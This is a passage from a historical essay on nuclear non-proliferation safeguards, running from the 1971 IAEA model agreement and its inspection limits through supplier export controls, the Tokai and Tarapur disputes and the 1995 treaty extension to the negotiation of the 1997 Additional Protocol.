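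### The ceiling on inspection effort

Committee members also wanted a definite limit on how much time inspectors could spend in their plants. Paragraph 80 of the IAEA text sets one for each class of plant. For a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, other than a reactor or a sealed store, the limit is

maximum routine inspection = 30 × √E person-days a year

where E is the plant's stock or its annual throughput, whichever is larger, in effective kilograms. A person-day is a day on which one inspector has access to the plant for up to eight hours, and 300 of them make a person-year. The maximum for such a plant is never set below 1.5 person-years, or 450 person-days.

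Suppose a reprocessing plant separates 400 kilograms of plutonium a year and never holds more than that. Plutonium counts at its full weight, so E is 400 and the ceiling is 30 × √400 = 600 person-days a year. That is enough to have one inspector in the plant every day of the year and a second there about two days out of three.

| Type of plant | Yearly ceiling for each plant, in person-days | Example |
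|---|---|---|
| Reactor or sealed store | 50 | Ten reactors: 500 in total |
| Other plant with plutonium or uranium above 5 percent | 30 × √E, or 450 if that is more | 400 kg of plutonium: 600 |
| Any other plant | 100 + 0.4 × E | 500 tonnes of uranium at 4 percent (E = 800): 420 |

These ceilings apply to plants with more than five effective kilograms of material. Plants with five or less get at most one routine inspection a year. The Agency can pool the inspection allowances for all of a country's plants in the same class and use more of the total at some than at others, but the state can ask for talks if it thinks one plant is being inspected too much.

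Because the ceiling rises with the square root of the amount of plutonium, a plant with 1,600 kilograms has a ceiling of 1,200 person-days, only twice that of a plant with 400 kilograms. This is partly reasonable, since reading a scale takes about as long whatever is on it. But measurement errors can matter more in a big plant. If measurements were off by 1 percent, the smaller plant could lose track of 4 kilograms and the larger one 16, roughly enough for two bombs by the IAEA's usual measure of 8 kilograms each.

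The Agency is supposed to stay below these ceilings where it can. It should inspect less where a state's accounts are prompt and accurate, where the people who keep them are independent of the plant operators, and where the state's nuclear industry depends on trade with other countries. Imai suspected that the committee would have written these paragraphs differently with more time. Still, they left room for continuous inspection at the most dangerous plants. Confining inspectors to strategic points, and giving them no routine way to look for other plants, was a more serious restriction than the ceilings.

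### Euratom and Japan

The European states in Euratom still had to settle how its inspectors would work with the IAEA's. When the five members without nuclear weapons signed the treaty, they declared that they would ratify it only after Euratom and the IAEA had reached an agreement. They wanted the IAEA to check Euratom's methods rather than inspect directly. According to Shaker, they also had a private understanding with the United States that it would keep supplying them with nuclear material in the meantime. This made it easier to wait, though they could have lost the supplies if the talks had failed.

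Euratom and the IAEA began talks in November 1971 and had a text by July 1972, after seven rounds. The IAEA's board approved it in September, but it did not take effect until February 1977 because Euratom first had to rewrite its own safeguards regulations.

Under the agreement, Euratom kept its inspectors and system. The IAEA treats the participating countries as a single area, tries not to duplicate Euratom's work, and considers Euratom's effectiveness when deciding how much to inspect. But the IAEA also makes its own measurements and observations, and the two organisations developed joint inspections. Goldschmidt considered the European gain modest. The Europeans had asked for exemption from IAEA inspection but got recognition of Euratom as the equivalent of a national accounting system.

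Japan, which had no regional organisation to protect it, made it known that it wanted the same treatment as Euratom. Its delegate told the United Nations in 1968 that his government expected "identical standards" for all non-nuclear-weapon states, including those with a regional system. Imai called for "complete equality of treatment". Other governments also delayed ratifying, or slowed their talks with the Agency, until they could see what terms the Europeans got.

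The committee met much of this demand by giving national accounting systems a formal role. The Agency would verify a single country's accounts much as it would Euratom's, so a state outside Western Europe could earn lighter inspection by keeping good records. Ungerer said this answered "a serious request by several States". Shaker reports that Japan's eventual agreement had terms similar to Euratom's, and links them to the quality of Japan's accounting system.

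Equality with the nuclear-weapon states was harder to achieve. Ungerer wrote that the fear of commercial discrimination would not disappear entirely until civil material in those states was also under adequate safeguards. The American and British voluntary offers did not meet that condition, because each government could decide which plants to exclude. Goldschmidt compared the two governments to a traveller who may choose which suitcases the customs officers examine. He also doubted that the IAEA would spend much money on inspections with no practical value.

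### Who paid

Inspecting a country with dozens of plants costs far more than inspecting one with none, and the treaty did not settle who should pay. The committee decided to keep safeguards in the IAEA's regular budget, which all members fund whether or not they have joined the treaty. Kratzer defended this by arguing that every member benefits from safeguards. The few treaty members outside the IAEA would reimburse the Agency for the full cost of inspecting them.

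Poorer members objected to paying for inspections in rich countries. The IAEA Bulletin's *Ready for negotiation* (1971) reports that the committee therefore recommended adjusting the contributions of countries with low incomes per head. Ungerer wrote that in practice developing countries' payments towards safeguards would stay at about their 1971 level, and richer members would cover the growth in costs.

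The inspected state bears its own expenses, but the Agency pays for any extra measurements or samples its inspectors request. The Agency also refunds unusual expenses it causes, if it agreed to them beforehand. An industrial country therefore does not receive a larger bill each time the Agency inspects another of its plants.

The total cost of safeguards remained manageable during the 1970s. Shaker puts it at $12.0 million in 1978, about a fifth of the Agency's $59.0 million budget, with 131 inspectors available by the end of the year. The inspectorate had grown more slowly than planners expected, partly because better techniques reduced the need for visits and partly because several countries with large nuclear industries had stayed out of the treaty or were still waiting for their agreements.

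### Special inspections and undeclared material

The committee did let the IAEA seek access beyond the strategic points. The IAEA can ask for a special inspection, which may involve extra visits or access to other places, if it considers a state's explanations and the results of routine inspections inadequate. It must consult the state at once, and it gets the additional access "in agreement with the State".

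If the state refuses, the dispute can go to the board or to a tribunal of three arbitrators, whose decision is binding. If the board decides that action is "essential and urgent", it can call on the state to act without delay, even if the arbitrators have not yet ruled. If the Agency still can't verify that no material has been diverted to weapons, the board can report the state to the Security Council and the General Assembly.

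These powers are considerable on paper, but the Agency needs a reason to use them. Routine inspections cover the plants and material a state has declared. If a government kept a second set of plants secret and its declared accounts balanced, the Agency might never have a reason to use these powers.

People later disagreed about whether the agreement covered such plants. After Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi research reactor, in 1981, Americans who had recently worked as IAEA inspectors said publicly that their job was limited to verifying what Iraq had declared. *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997) argues that this contradicted the agreement's text, which gives the IAEA the "right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards apply to all material in all peaceful nuclear activities. The US government commissioned a history of the negotiations to establish what the drafters had intended. The history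 was finished in 1984, but the government kept it classified until 1996, four years after the IAEA's board had reaffirmed that the agreement extended to undeclared material.

Laura Rockwood, formerly the IAEA's chief safeguards lawyer, has defended this reading. Arms Control Law's *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014), a blog post by a critic of the reading, objects that her defence relies on a source that gives little attention to the views of non-US governments. The critic prefers a later US-funded history, which found that in the 1990s most governments and the IAEA's own staff either wanted new legal authority for stronger inspections or assumed that they needed it.

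That finding is weaker evidence than the critic suggests. As the history explains, governments in the 1990s may have wanted a new agreement simply to avoid a long legal quarrel. They were also discussing whether the Agency could use particular new methods, a separate question from whether hidden material was subject to safeguards. The word "all" is hard to read as "all declared", but the drafters gave inspectors few practical means of finding undeclared material.

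The delegates' intentions in 1971 may be impossible to establish. Peter Kelly, the British delegate, fondly recalled that they celebrated the end of their work by singing a "Safeguards' Song" with the chorus "We Agree!", but Imai noted in the same set of articles that they had not always shared the same understanding of what they had agreed to write. They also left much to be settled in the subsidiary arrangements, which the Agency would negotiate with one government at a time.

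### Wide acceptance, narrow inspection

The limits largely satisfied the governments that had asked for them. Ungerer thought that without an agreement in Vienna, several countries would have found it difficult or impossible to ratify the treaty. Finland and Austria initialled their safeguards agreements almost immediately. By March 2009, 159 states had concluded agreements based on the model (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010, *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*).

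In 1975 the first conference to review the treaty noted that inspections had respected states' sovereign rights and had not hampered their economic or technological development. That judgment came before the Euratom agreement was in force, when some of the largest nuclear industries had little experience of the new system.

In exchange for states' acceptance of safeguards, inspectors looked mainly where those states directed them. In 1989 the IAEA still described its inspection goals mainly as confirming that a plant's records were correct and doing certain checks on time. In 1991 it emerged that Iraq had done some of its secret weapons work in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting.

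## 1974 to 1995: suppliers add conditions after the treaty is signed, and the treaty becomes permanent

India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from CIRUS, the research reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The United States had supplied the reactor's heavy water. In June the Canadian foreign minister, Mitchell Sharp, asked Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, how anyone could stop the technology from spreading. Kissinger had no real answer and conceded that American safeguards had been "lousy" too.

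India had stayed out of the NPT, and CIRUS had no formal safeguards agreement, so India had not deceived the new inspection system. Exporters still concluded that they had been selling too freely, and their new restrictions also applied to countries that had joined the treaty and opened all their plants to inspectors.

### The exporters' private meetings

Some exporters were already coordinating their rules. Since 1971 they had met as the Zangger Committee to settle which exports required safeguards under Article III, and in September 1974 the committee published a "trigger list" of those exports. The list covered only materials and equipment, so companies could still sell designs and know-how freely. France, a major exporter, had refused to sign the treaty and did not take part.

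*Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (National Security Archive, 2014) describes how Washington tried to fill these gaps. Kissinger chose a quiet meeting of the most advanced nuclear industrial states instead of a large public conference. The meeting left out nearly all the countries that would have to buy under the new rules.

The French were the hardest to persuade. Their diplomats did not want to join a "cartel" of nuclear "haves", or to seem to gang up on countries outside the treaty and even some inside it. West Germany and Japan were unlikely to take part without France. In April 1975 Kissinger promised the French that the group would act by consensus, leave existing contracts unaffected and keep its meetings confidential. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan then met in London, in what became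 known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

In November 1975 the seven suppliers agreed on guidelines, which each government would apply through its own export controls. A buyer had to accept IAEA safeguards on its purchases, protect them from theft and promise not to use them to make nuclear explosives. The suppliers also agreed to show "restraint" in exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology. Bailey and colleagues point out that the suppliers meant this to apply to treaty members as well as outsiders.

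Canada wanted to sell only to countries that had put all their nuclear material under safeguards, known as full-scope safeguards. France called this "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations", and Kissinger would not risk losing the French over it. A country outside the treaty could therefore buy a reactor and accept inspection of that reactor alone, while a treaty member had to accept inspection of all its nuclear material. The exporters had limited what treaty members could buy without giving members any advantage over non-members. They did not require full-scope safeguards from new customers until 1992, and in 2008 they exempted India.

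By early 1978, when the IAEA published the guidelines, the group had fifteen members. American officials had hesitated to publish a text that did not require full-scope safeguards, but they also wanted to dispel Third World suspicions of a "secret cartel". The members still could not agree on their next steps. They stopped meeting that year and did not meet formally again until 1991.

### Brazil signs before the rules apply

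In June 1975, while the exporters were still negotiating, West Germany agreed to sell Brazil a series of power reactors and the technology for enrichment and reprocessing. American officials thought the safeguards on the sale were too loose, and news of it made them more eager to bring France into the group. But Kissinger had promised that decisions would not be retroactive, so Washington could only raise the matter directly with the West Germans. When the Americans proposed a long moratorium on exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology in 1976, the West Germans were uncomfortable, partly because of what it would mean for their deal with Brazil.

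Brazil, which had refused to sign the NPT, now had a contract for the same technology that exporters were preparing to withhold from countries that had signed.

### The American law of 1978

President Carter signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act on 10 March 1978. American companies could make major nuclear exports only to countries that had a cooperation agreement with the United States, now usually called a 123 agreement after a section of the Atomic Energy Act. The new law set nine requirements for these agreements, including that the buyer get American approval before reprocessing fuel from the United States or passing material to anyone else. Non-nuclear-weapon states also had to accept full-scope safeguards. The law told the president to begin renegotiating existing agreements immediately, so it affected countries that had already bought their reactors.

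In return, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 95-242* (1978) committed the United States to provide "a reliable supply of nuclear fuel" to countries with policies designed to prevent proliferation. The law also called for an international fuel authority and international stores of spent fuel, which would give countries less reason to build their own enrichment and reprocessing plants.

GAO's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, judged that the fuel assurances had either not materialised or offered little incentive. The United States had also offered to take back limited amounts of foreign spent fuel but had not done so in three years. GAO advised it to carry out the offer or withdraw it. Most partners were reluctant to renegotiate, and the attempt had strained relations with some of them. Even the European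 allies were exempt only as long as the president renewed their exemption every year.

The auditors also found some encouraging changes. Twelve more countries had ratified the NPT since 1978, and the rush for enrichment and reprocessing plants that many had predicted had slowed somewhat. They could not tell whether the law had caused either change. The United States had imposed its new conditions at once but had barely started the projects that most of the benefits depended on.

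### Fuel for Tarapur

India's first nuclear power station, at Tarapur, had American reactors, and the United States had agreed in 1963 to supply their fuel. Tarapur was under safeguards, but other Indian plants were not, and the new law required safeguards at all of them. According to *Not Much beyond “Carterpuri”* (Sarkar 2019), Carter hoped that Prime Minister Morarji Desai would accept this to keep the fuel coming, but Carter's diplomacy achieved little of substance.

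In 1980 the American nuclear regulator voted 5–0 against sending India 38 tons of fuel, according to *Nuclear Proliferation* (1980) by the League of Conservation Voters, a campaign group. Carter overruled the regulator. The House of Representatives voted 299–98 to block the shipment, the group's *Sale of Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980) reports, but the Senate had to agree. Carter telephoned wavering senators from Air Force One, according to a press report quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. On 24 September the Senate let the shipment go ahead by 48 votes to 46.

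The White House argued in *Shipment of Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980) that the vote would support its talks with India on bringing all Indian plants under safeguards. India never agreed to that. In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead. The next year they disagreed over spare parts, and nine senators responded to an "urgent request" from India with *Senate Resolution 198* (1983).

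India had refused to join the treaty, so a treaty member might have been glad of its stricter treatment. But any government that bought American fuel could see that India had kept its supply by a margin of two votes in a foreign legislature, under a law passed fifteen years after the original agreement, and that India had found another seller.

### The dispute over Tokai

Japan had done most of what the exporters wanted. It had helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and in 1976 it ratified the NPT, which put all its nuclear material under safeguards. It had bought a pilot reprocessing plant from France and was building it at Tokai-mura. According to the State Department's *US Japanese Negotiations on the Tokai Mura Reprocessing Facility*, a November 1980 briefing paper, the US government had urged Japan in the late 1960s to build the plant.

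Japan's reprocessing plant was ready in 1977, just as Carter turned against reprocessing. Under a 1968 agreement, Japan needed American permission to operate it, so Carter could keep it closed without breaking any promise in the treaty. Japanese leaders saw plutonium as a way to depend less on imported oil, and Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda called the issue a matter of "life or death". Smith, Holbrooke and Nye's *Options Paper to the President on the Japanese Nuclear Reprocessing Facility* (1977) notes that the American ambassador, Mike Mansfield, considered it the most critical issue between the two countries.

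American officials first hoped to modify the plant so that its plutonium would be harder to use in a bomb, but they gave up on every option that experts from the two countries studied. Mansfield warned that keeping the plant closed would damage relations with Japan, and The Japan Times' *U.S. withdrew opposition to Tokai plant* (2003) credits him with changing Carter's mind.

The compromise of September 1977 let Japan reprocess up to 99 tonnes of American-origin fuel. Japan agreed to store the plutonium for the first two years rather than turn it into reactor fuel, according to *Nuclear fuel cycle in Japan*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Japan also agreed to consult Washington before any major step towards a second plant.

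This arrangement soon needed renewing, because by November 1980 Japan had reprocessed about 79 tonnes and expected to reach the limit within months. According to a State Department telegram (1981), the next interim deal, in January 1981, allowed another 50 tons if Japan made no move towards a second plant before June. Japan had invested heavily in its nuclear industry but was getting permission to run its plant for only a few months at a time.

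Some American officials also disliked the process. By 1979 Gerard Smith, Carter's representative on non-proliferation, wanted to let Japan reprocess without asking for consent (National Security Archive, *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang*). The Reagan administration relaxed control over Tokai in October 1981. Mansfield, still ambassador, had called the American curbs a "thorn in the Japanese side", but Senator John Glenn opposed an exception for Japan (National Security Archive, 2019).

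Negotiators finished a lasting settlement in 1987, and it took effect in July 1988. For thirty years, Japan could reprocess American-origin fuel at home and store the plutonium without asking the United States each time. It could also send spent fuel to Britain and France for reprocessing and bring the plutonium back. The consent covered Japanese plants not yet built. Sweden, Norway and Finland had received narrower terms a few years earlier. They could send fuel to Britain and France without asking, but needed further approval to bring the plutonium home.

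Majorities of both foreign affairs committees in Congress objected to the Japanese terms. GAO's *B-230201* (1988), a legal opinion written for Congress, concluded that the terms violated American law. The law required the government, before approving reprocessing in a non-nuclear-weapon state, to give foremost consideration to whether it would have "timely warning" of any diversion, meaning enough time to act before the state could make a bomb. GAO's lawyers thought nobody could judge this thirty years ahead, and they proposed stating the conditions in the agreement and approving each request through a faster procedure. Congress let the agreement take effect anyway.

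The Wisconsin Project, a research group critical of the deal, calculated that the United States controlled over 80 percent of Japan's plutonium through its consent rights. Its testimony, *Proposed Nuclear Trade Agreement with Japan*, nevertheless agreed with the Reagan administration that the deal would make trade more predictable, at least for Japan, because the main source of uncertainty had been that Washington might use those rights.

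Japan obtained the assurance it wanted eleven years after it finished the plant. Its importance as an ally helped a great deal, as Mansfield's warnings show, and a country with less influence could not count on the same result. When the United States later refused South Korea's request for consent to reprocess, a South Korean journalist complained that his country had "second class status". Steven Miller's essay in *Nuclear Collisions*, by Miller, Al-Assad and colleagues, cites this as a sign of how bitter such disputes can become even between allies.

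### The quarrel over Article IV

Developing countries protested against the new export rules at two nuclear conferences in 1977, in Persepolis and Salzburg. They did so again at the NPT review conference of 1980, which ended without an agreed declaration partly because of this dispute. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing states that negotiates jointly at these conferences, has made the same case ever since. The argument runs as follows:

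1. Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and promises the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.
2. Non-nuclear members renounced the bomb and accepted inspection of all their nuclear material. The treaty asks for no other proof that their programmes are peaceful.
3. Exporters then restricted sales, even to members that had passed every inspection. They agreed on the restrictions in a group outside the treaty, where most buyers had no seat.

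The exporters therefore changed the terms after the other side had met its obligations. In 1980 the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, responded by demanding that exporters honour their contracts with treaty members, stop threatening supply cut-offs to get stricter terms, and refrain from imposing conditions unilaterally.

Western and Soviet-bloc governments replied that they were honouring Article IV and had considerably increased their technical assistance since 1975. The increase was real, but few of the complaints were about technical assistance such as fellowships and laboratory equipment.

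Ford (2005) gave a fuller legal reply much later in *NPT Article IV*, a speech for the United States at that year's review conference. Ford argued that the words "fullest possible" allow for the possibility that exchange may have limits. The treaty does not oblige any exporter to cooperate with a particular country or share a particular technology. Exporters must consider whether a sale would help someone build a bomb, since Article I forbids nuclear-weapon states to assist in that. Ford said the treaty did not address whether a member in good standing had a right to develop the full fuel cycle.

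Suppliers also had a practical reason for restraint. In 1976 the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter warned that countries could come very close to a bomb without breaking any rule. A government with a reprocessing plant and a stock of plutonium could pass every inspection, then leave the treaty and finish a weapon quickly.

Ford's reply is convincing against the claim that someone must sell a country a reprocessing plant, since negotiators had rejected amendments to that effect in the 1960s. It is a much weaker answer to the Group of 77's demand about contracts. Japan's problem in 1977 was that it could not start a plant it had already built with American encouragement. The United States was within its rights, but a government deciding whether to rely on foreign suppliers needs to know how they will use their rights.

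Buyers also resented having no say in the rules. Mohamed Shaker, the Egyptian diplomat who presided over the 1985 review conference, later said that fuel guarantees would not be enough and that users "must be involved in decisions affecting their economic development". Miller and colleagues quote him alongside a 2010 non-aligned paper that objected to limiting technology on the grounds of its "alleged 'sensitivity'". Exporters could have involved buyers in decisions, as Shaker proposed, and still refused to sell them reprocessing plants.

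### Attempts at a settlement

The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation began in October 1977, largely under American pressure. For more than two years, governments studied whether nuclear fuel could be made and used in ways that would be harder to turn to weapons. They found no technical solution that would let every country have the whole fuel cycle safely, so exporters and their customers still faced the political question of which countries to trust with it.

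Meanwhile, an IAEA group discussed storing surplus plutonium under the Agency's control, which the Agency's statute had allowed since 1956. After four years of talks, its members still disagreed about how to define a surplus and when a country could have its plutonium back. Some wanted no conditions on its return, some wanted strict safeguards, and others wanted the Agency to be able to refuse to return it. In 1956 India had objected to giving the Agency such a power.

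The IAEA set up a Committee on Assurances of Supply in June 1980 to deal with the buyers' main worry. It considered a fuel bank, emergency supplies and common principles for nuclear trade. Exporters wanted to link reliable supply to a firm commitment against proliferation, but the committee included countries that had refused to join the NPT. Bailey and colleagues say the main obstacle was the lack of a binding commitment shared by all members. The committee stopped work in 1987, after 21 sessions, without agreeing on principles.

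Developing countries also persuaded the UN General Assembly in 1980 to call a conference on peaceful nuclear cooperation. They expected it to meet in 1983, but disagreements over its purpose delayed it until March 1987. Several non-aligned states asked for unrestricted access to technology, while other governments wanted stronger non-proliferation rules first. After nearly three weeks in Geneva, the delegates had not agreed on principles either.

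By then, buyers had less reason to fear for their supplies. An IAEA review of the years 1980 to 1988 described a strong "buyer's market". Some countries had suffered interruptions, but all of these stemmed from disputes that predated 1980, and most of the affected buyers had found another source. Exporters had begun to worry about finding customers. The buyer's market made the lack of a formal guarantee easier to accept and gave exporters little reason to offer one.

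At the end of 1983, only 12 of the world's 313 power reactors were in developing states. An IAEA expert group reported in 1987 that financing was a major problem, because lenders doubted these countries' credit and export-credit rules favoured coal and oil plants. Controls on nuclear exports were not the main obstacle. Many of the governments that complained about limits on reprocessing technology could not have afforded a reactor. But they had given up the right to build nuclear weapons, and they objected to other countries deciding afterwards which peaceful technology they could be trusted with.

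### 1995: a permanent treaty

The treaty's 25-year term ended in 1995, and its members met in New York from 17 April to 12 May to decide, by majority if necessary, how long to extend it. Four of the five nuclear-weapon states, their allies and many non-aligned states wanted to make the treaty permanent, according to *Reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1998) by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group. About 25 non-aligned states preferred a shorter or renewable extension, such as repeated 25-year terms, but they did not agree on a single proposal.

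Disarmament was the main reason some states wanted another deadline. The Acronym Institute's *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995) records the Non-Aligned Movement's complaint that nuclear stockpiles were larger than in 1970, despite recent cuts. Venezuela's delegate said that Article VI's phrase "at an early date" could not possibly mean 25 years later. Even within the European Union, Austria, Ireland and Sweden refused to endorse a statement that the arms race was over.

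The countries that wanted a shorter term were too few to stop a permanent extension. But the nuclear-weapon states did not want a permanent treaty that a resentful minority had voted against, so these countries could ask for something in return for their consent. On 11 May 1995, the conference made the treaty permanent without a vote, as part of a package whose aim one of its main promoters described as "permanence with accountability". The package also contained two other decisions and a resolution on the Middle East.

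| Part of the package | What it promised | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Principles and objectives | A treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996, talks on ending production of nuclear material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce arsenals | Countries signed a test ban in 1996, but it has not entered into force. There is no treaty on production |
| Stronger review process | Preparatory meetings in each of the three years before a review conference, with power to recommend action | At the first meeting, in 1997, the nuclear-weapon states resisted giving the new process a substantive role |
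| Middle East resolution | Efforts to bring every state in the region into the treaty, and to create a zone free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction | Israel has not joined, and the zone does not exist |

The principles also reaffirmed the right to peaceful nuclear energy, called for "preferential treatment" of non-nuclear members and asked for more openness about export controls. New customers would have to accept full-scope safeguards, so treaty members gained the advantage over outsiders that exporters had failed to give them in 1975. But the exporters did not agree to export enrichment and reprocessing technology more freely, or to give buyers a vote on the rules.

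The promises were politically binding but not legally enforceable, while the extension made the treaty legally permanent. Some non-aligned governments felt cheated by the decision to extend it without a vote, and the conference failed to agree on a declaration reviewing the treaty's record.

Arab states had the most specific grievance. Fourteen of them, led by Egypt, had insisted on the Middle East resolution, which the United States, Britain and Russia sponsored. Hisham Badr, an Egyptian ambassador, later said that people in the region felt they had been "tricked into giving concessions for promises that never materialized". Israel had never joined the treaty and did not consider itself bound by the resolution, so the sponsors had promised to work for something they could not deliver on their own.

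If the treaty had been extended for renewable 25-year terms, the nuclear-weapon states would have had to negotiate its renewal with the other members in 2020. Permanent extension removed that deadline. Any member can still block the final document of a review conference, and the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all ended without one. But a failed conference mostly causes embarrassment. If the treaty had lapsed, every non-nuclear member would have been released from its promise not to build nuclear weapons.

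Members could also still refuse new obligations. In 2009 the Arab League told a preparatory meeting that failure to carry out the Middle East resolution would be an "insurmountable obstacle" to many states accepting further commitments.

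## 1991 to 1997: Iraq's hidden programme and the negotiation of the Additional Protocol

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and IAEA inspectors visited the plants it had declared. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Agency learned that Iraq had also been running a secret nuclear weapons programme. The director general reported the violation to the IAEA's board that August, and the Agency and its members began to review the safeguards rules. The review led to the Additional Protocol, which the board approved on 15 May 1997.

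### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq broke its safeguards agreement by hiding nuclear material, but the agreement also made hiding it fairly easy. Rosenthal and colleagues think the IAEA could have applied the rules better, but they mostly blame the rules themselves.

Iraq did some of its secret work in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting. Inspectors had no routine right to enter these neighbouring buildings, which lay outside the agreed strategic points, and the Agency was unlikely to find grounds for a special inspection in the accounts of the declared plants.

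The Agency also knew little about the rest of the country. Safeguards tracked nuclear material, so states had no general duty to report factories that made centrifuge parts, research that used no uranium, or imports of specialised equipment. IAEA staff later told the Protocol's negotiators that a country could develop centrifuges to a very advanced stage before using any nuclear material.

A remedy had to deal with both problems. Inspectors needed better information to decide which buildings to visit, and a right to enter more buildings so that they could follow it up.

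### Programme 93+2

The board made some changes quickly. In 1992 it revised what states must tell the Agency about the design of their plants and when they must do so. In December 1993 the IAEA's staff (the secretariat) presented a larger study called Programme 93+2, which was to produce proposals by early 1995.

The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997) describes how the secretariat divided its proposals into two parts. Part 1 contained the measures the secretariat thought it could carry out under existing agreements. These included surprise inspections, sensors that send data to the Agency by telephone or satellite, and environmental sampling, in which inspectors collect dust, soil or water and test it for traces of nuclear work. At an enrichment plant, such traces can reveal that the operator has enriched uranium further than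 it declared. By the end of June 1997, inspectors had taken baseline samples at eight enrichment plants in five states and at 39 hot cells (shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material) in 26 states.

Part 2 covered information about activities without nuclear material, and access beyond the strategic points. Spain suggested that the board could interpret the 1971 model agreement broadly enough to allow these measures, while Egypt wanted a restrictive reading. The secretariat was cautious, because each safeguards agreement was a contract with a particular state and the Agency could not reinterpret it alone. The Agency could have relied on voluntary permission, but a state could withdraw that at any time. The secretariat therefore drafted a protocol that each state would sign in addition to its existing agreement.

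In June 1996 the board set up a committee, known as Committee 24, to negotiate the text. Representatives of 61 states took part, and the longest of the four sessions held 26 meetings in twelve days. Rosenthal and colleagues follow the arguments through the committee's records, which are summaries and leave out the many private talks between delegates. Some governments mainly wanted to spare their industries cost and disruption, while others mainly wanted a stronger Agency. Both groups were concerned about what had happened in Iraq, which was in no position to influence them.

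### Where inspectors could go without a suspicion

The secretariat's first draft listed the places inspectors could visit but mostly didn't specify what reasons they would need. Japan, Egypt and Brazil wanted to allow complementary access, the new visits under the Protocol, only when the Agency had to resolve a question or an inconsistency in a state's declaration. Australia, Greece and Sweden were among the states that objected. Under the Japanese proposal, Iraq could have kept inspectors out of a building next to the one they were inspecting as long as its declaration looked consistent.

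The American delegation wanted inspectors to have largely unrestricted access at nuclear sites. It also wanted them to have a way of dealing with places that a state had kept secret, and said that anything less would mean "fighting the last war".

The committee agreed that inspectors may make selective visits to a nuclear site, or anywhere else a state has declared nuclear material, to check that nothing undeclared is going on, even if they have no suspicion. At other places, such as a private laboratory or a factory that makes centrifuge parts, they need a question or inconsistency to resolve. For environmental sampling, South Korea wanted inspectors to base such questions only on the state's declarations and the results of earlier visits. The secretariat pointed out that this would rule out published information, and nobody supported the proposal.

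The protocol also bars inspectors from checking a state's declaration "mechanistically or systematically". Japan and Germany had pressed for this limit because some governments felt that the older inspections were carried out routinely, with too little thought about whether each was useful.

Governments were also nervous about unfamiliar inspection techniques. Six of them, including Algeria, Belgium and Spain, wanted the Agency to get a state's agreement before using a new technique there. Germany preferred to leave the decision to the board so that the same methods would apply everywhere, and its view largely prevailed. The Agency has to consult the state, but the state can veto a technique only at places it has not declared. The board must also approve wide-area environmental sampling before the Agency uses it. Algeria asked for inspectors to take three samples each time, one of them for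 the state to analyse, and the secretariat replied that inspectors already did this.

### How much notice

The secretariat proposed requiring no notice for a further visit when inspectors were already on a site for another inspection, and 24 hours' notice for all other visits. Japan, Belgium, Egypt and Germany asked for 24 hours in every case. Algeria then proposed 36 hours, and Egypt and Syria proposed 48. In January 1997 Syria and Saudi Arabia argued for at least 48 hours or even 72, saying that countries had different procedures for admitting inspectors and their equipment.

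Part of the problem was practical, because the officials escorting inspectors might not have a key to a building that had nothing to do with nuclear material. The secretariat thought it unreasonable for an inspector to wait a day to see what was behind a door in the control room, but accepted that opening a neighbouring building might take a while if nobody used it every day.

The secretariat had tested short-notice access in field trials. In 34 of 35 cases, inspectors already at a site who asked to see another part of it got in within 15 minutes. Quick access was therefore feasible, but the hosts were cooperative, so the trials did not test how a government with something to hide would behave.

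Germany proposed the compromise that became the final rule on advance notice. The Agency must give at least 24 hours' notice of an ordinary visit. If inspectors are already on the site for another inspection, it can shorten this to two hours, or less in "exceptional circumstances". The notice must be in writing and give reasons.

Japan accepted the exception on the understanding that it meant something like "hot pursuit" or the kind of danger that had existed in Iraq. The secretariat found "hot pursuit" too dramatic and wanted to include cases where an inspector saw something they did not understand. The Agency alone decides whether the circumstances are exceptional.

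Some of the proposals for longer notice would have left inspectors worse off than under the 1971 model agreement, which already allowed a share of routine inspections without notice. When Syria and Saudi Arabia tried to reopen the 24-hour rule, the chairman cited the existing agreements and refused.

### Private property and "every reasonable effort"

The older safeguards applied to an industry that governments already regulated closely. The Protocol would also cover private laboratories and workshops that held no nuclear material. A government might have no legal power to question their owners, let alone send in a foreign inspector. Governments would have needed new laws controlling a wide range of private business to guarantee access everywhere.

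For most places without nuclear material, the secretariat's first draft let a state take account of its constitutional obligations on "proprietary rights or searches and seizures". Several governments wanted a broader exemption. Belgium suggested making a state's duty to report "subject to its national laws", and the secretariat answered that a state could then pass laws to neutralise the Protocol.

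Egypt wanted the preamble to mention each state's constitutional obligations and "the demands of sovereignty". Chile, Syria, Saudi Arabia, Iran and Algeria supported this. Seventeen other countries opposed it, arguing that the text already took account of constitutional duties and that a government exercises its sovereignty when it joins a treaty. The final preamble mentions only "the rights of individuals", which Germany proposed.

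Germany and Australia had the sharpest disagreement. Germany insisted that the Protocol protect individual rights throughout, particularly constitutional rights. Australia replied that a state could not sign a treaty and then use its domestic law to escape it. A democratic government cannot promise to ignore its own constitution, but a general exemption would have been most useful to a government that wanted to hide something.

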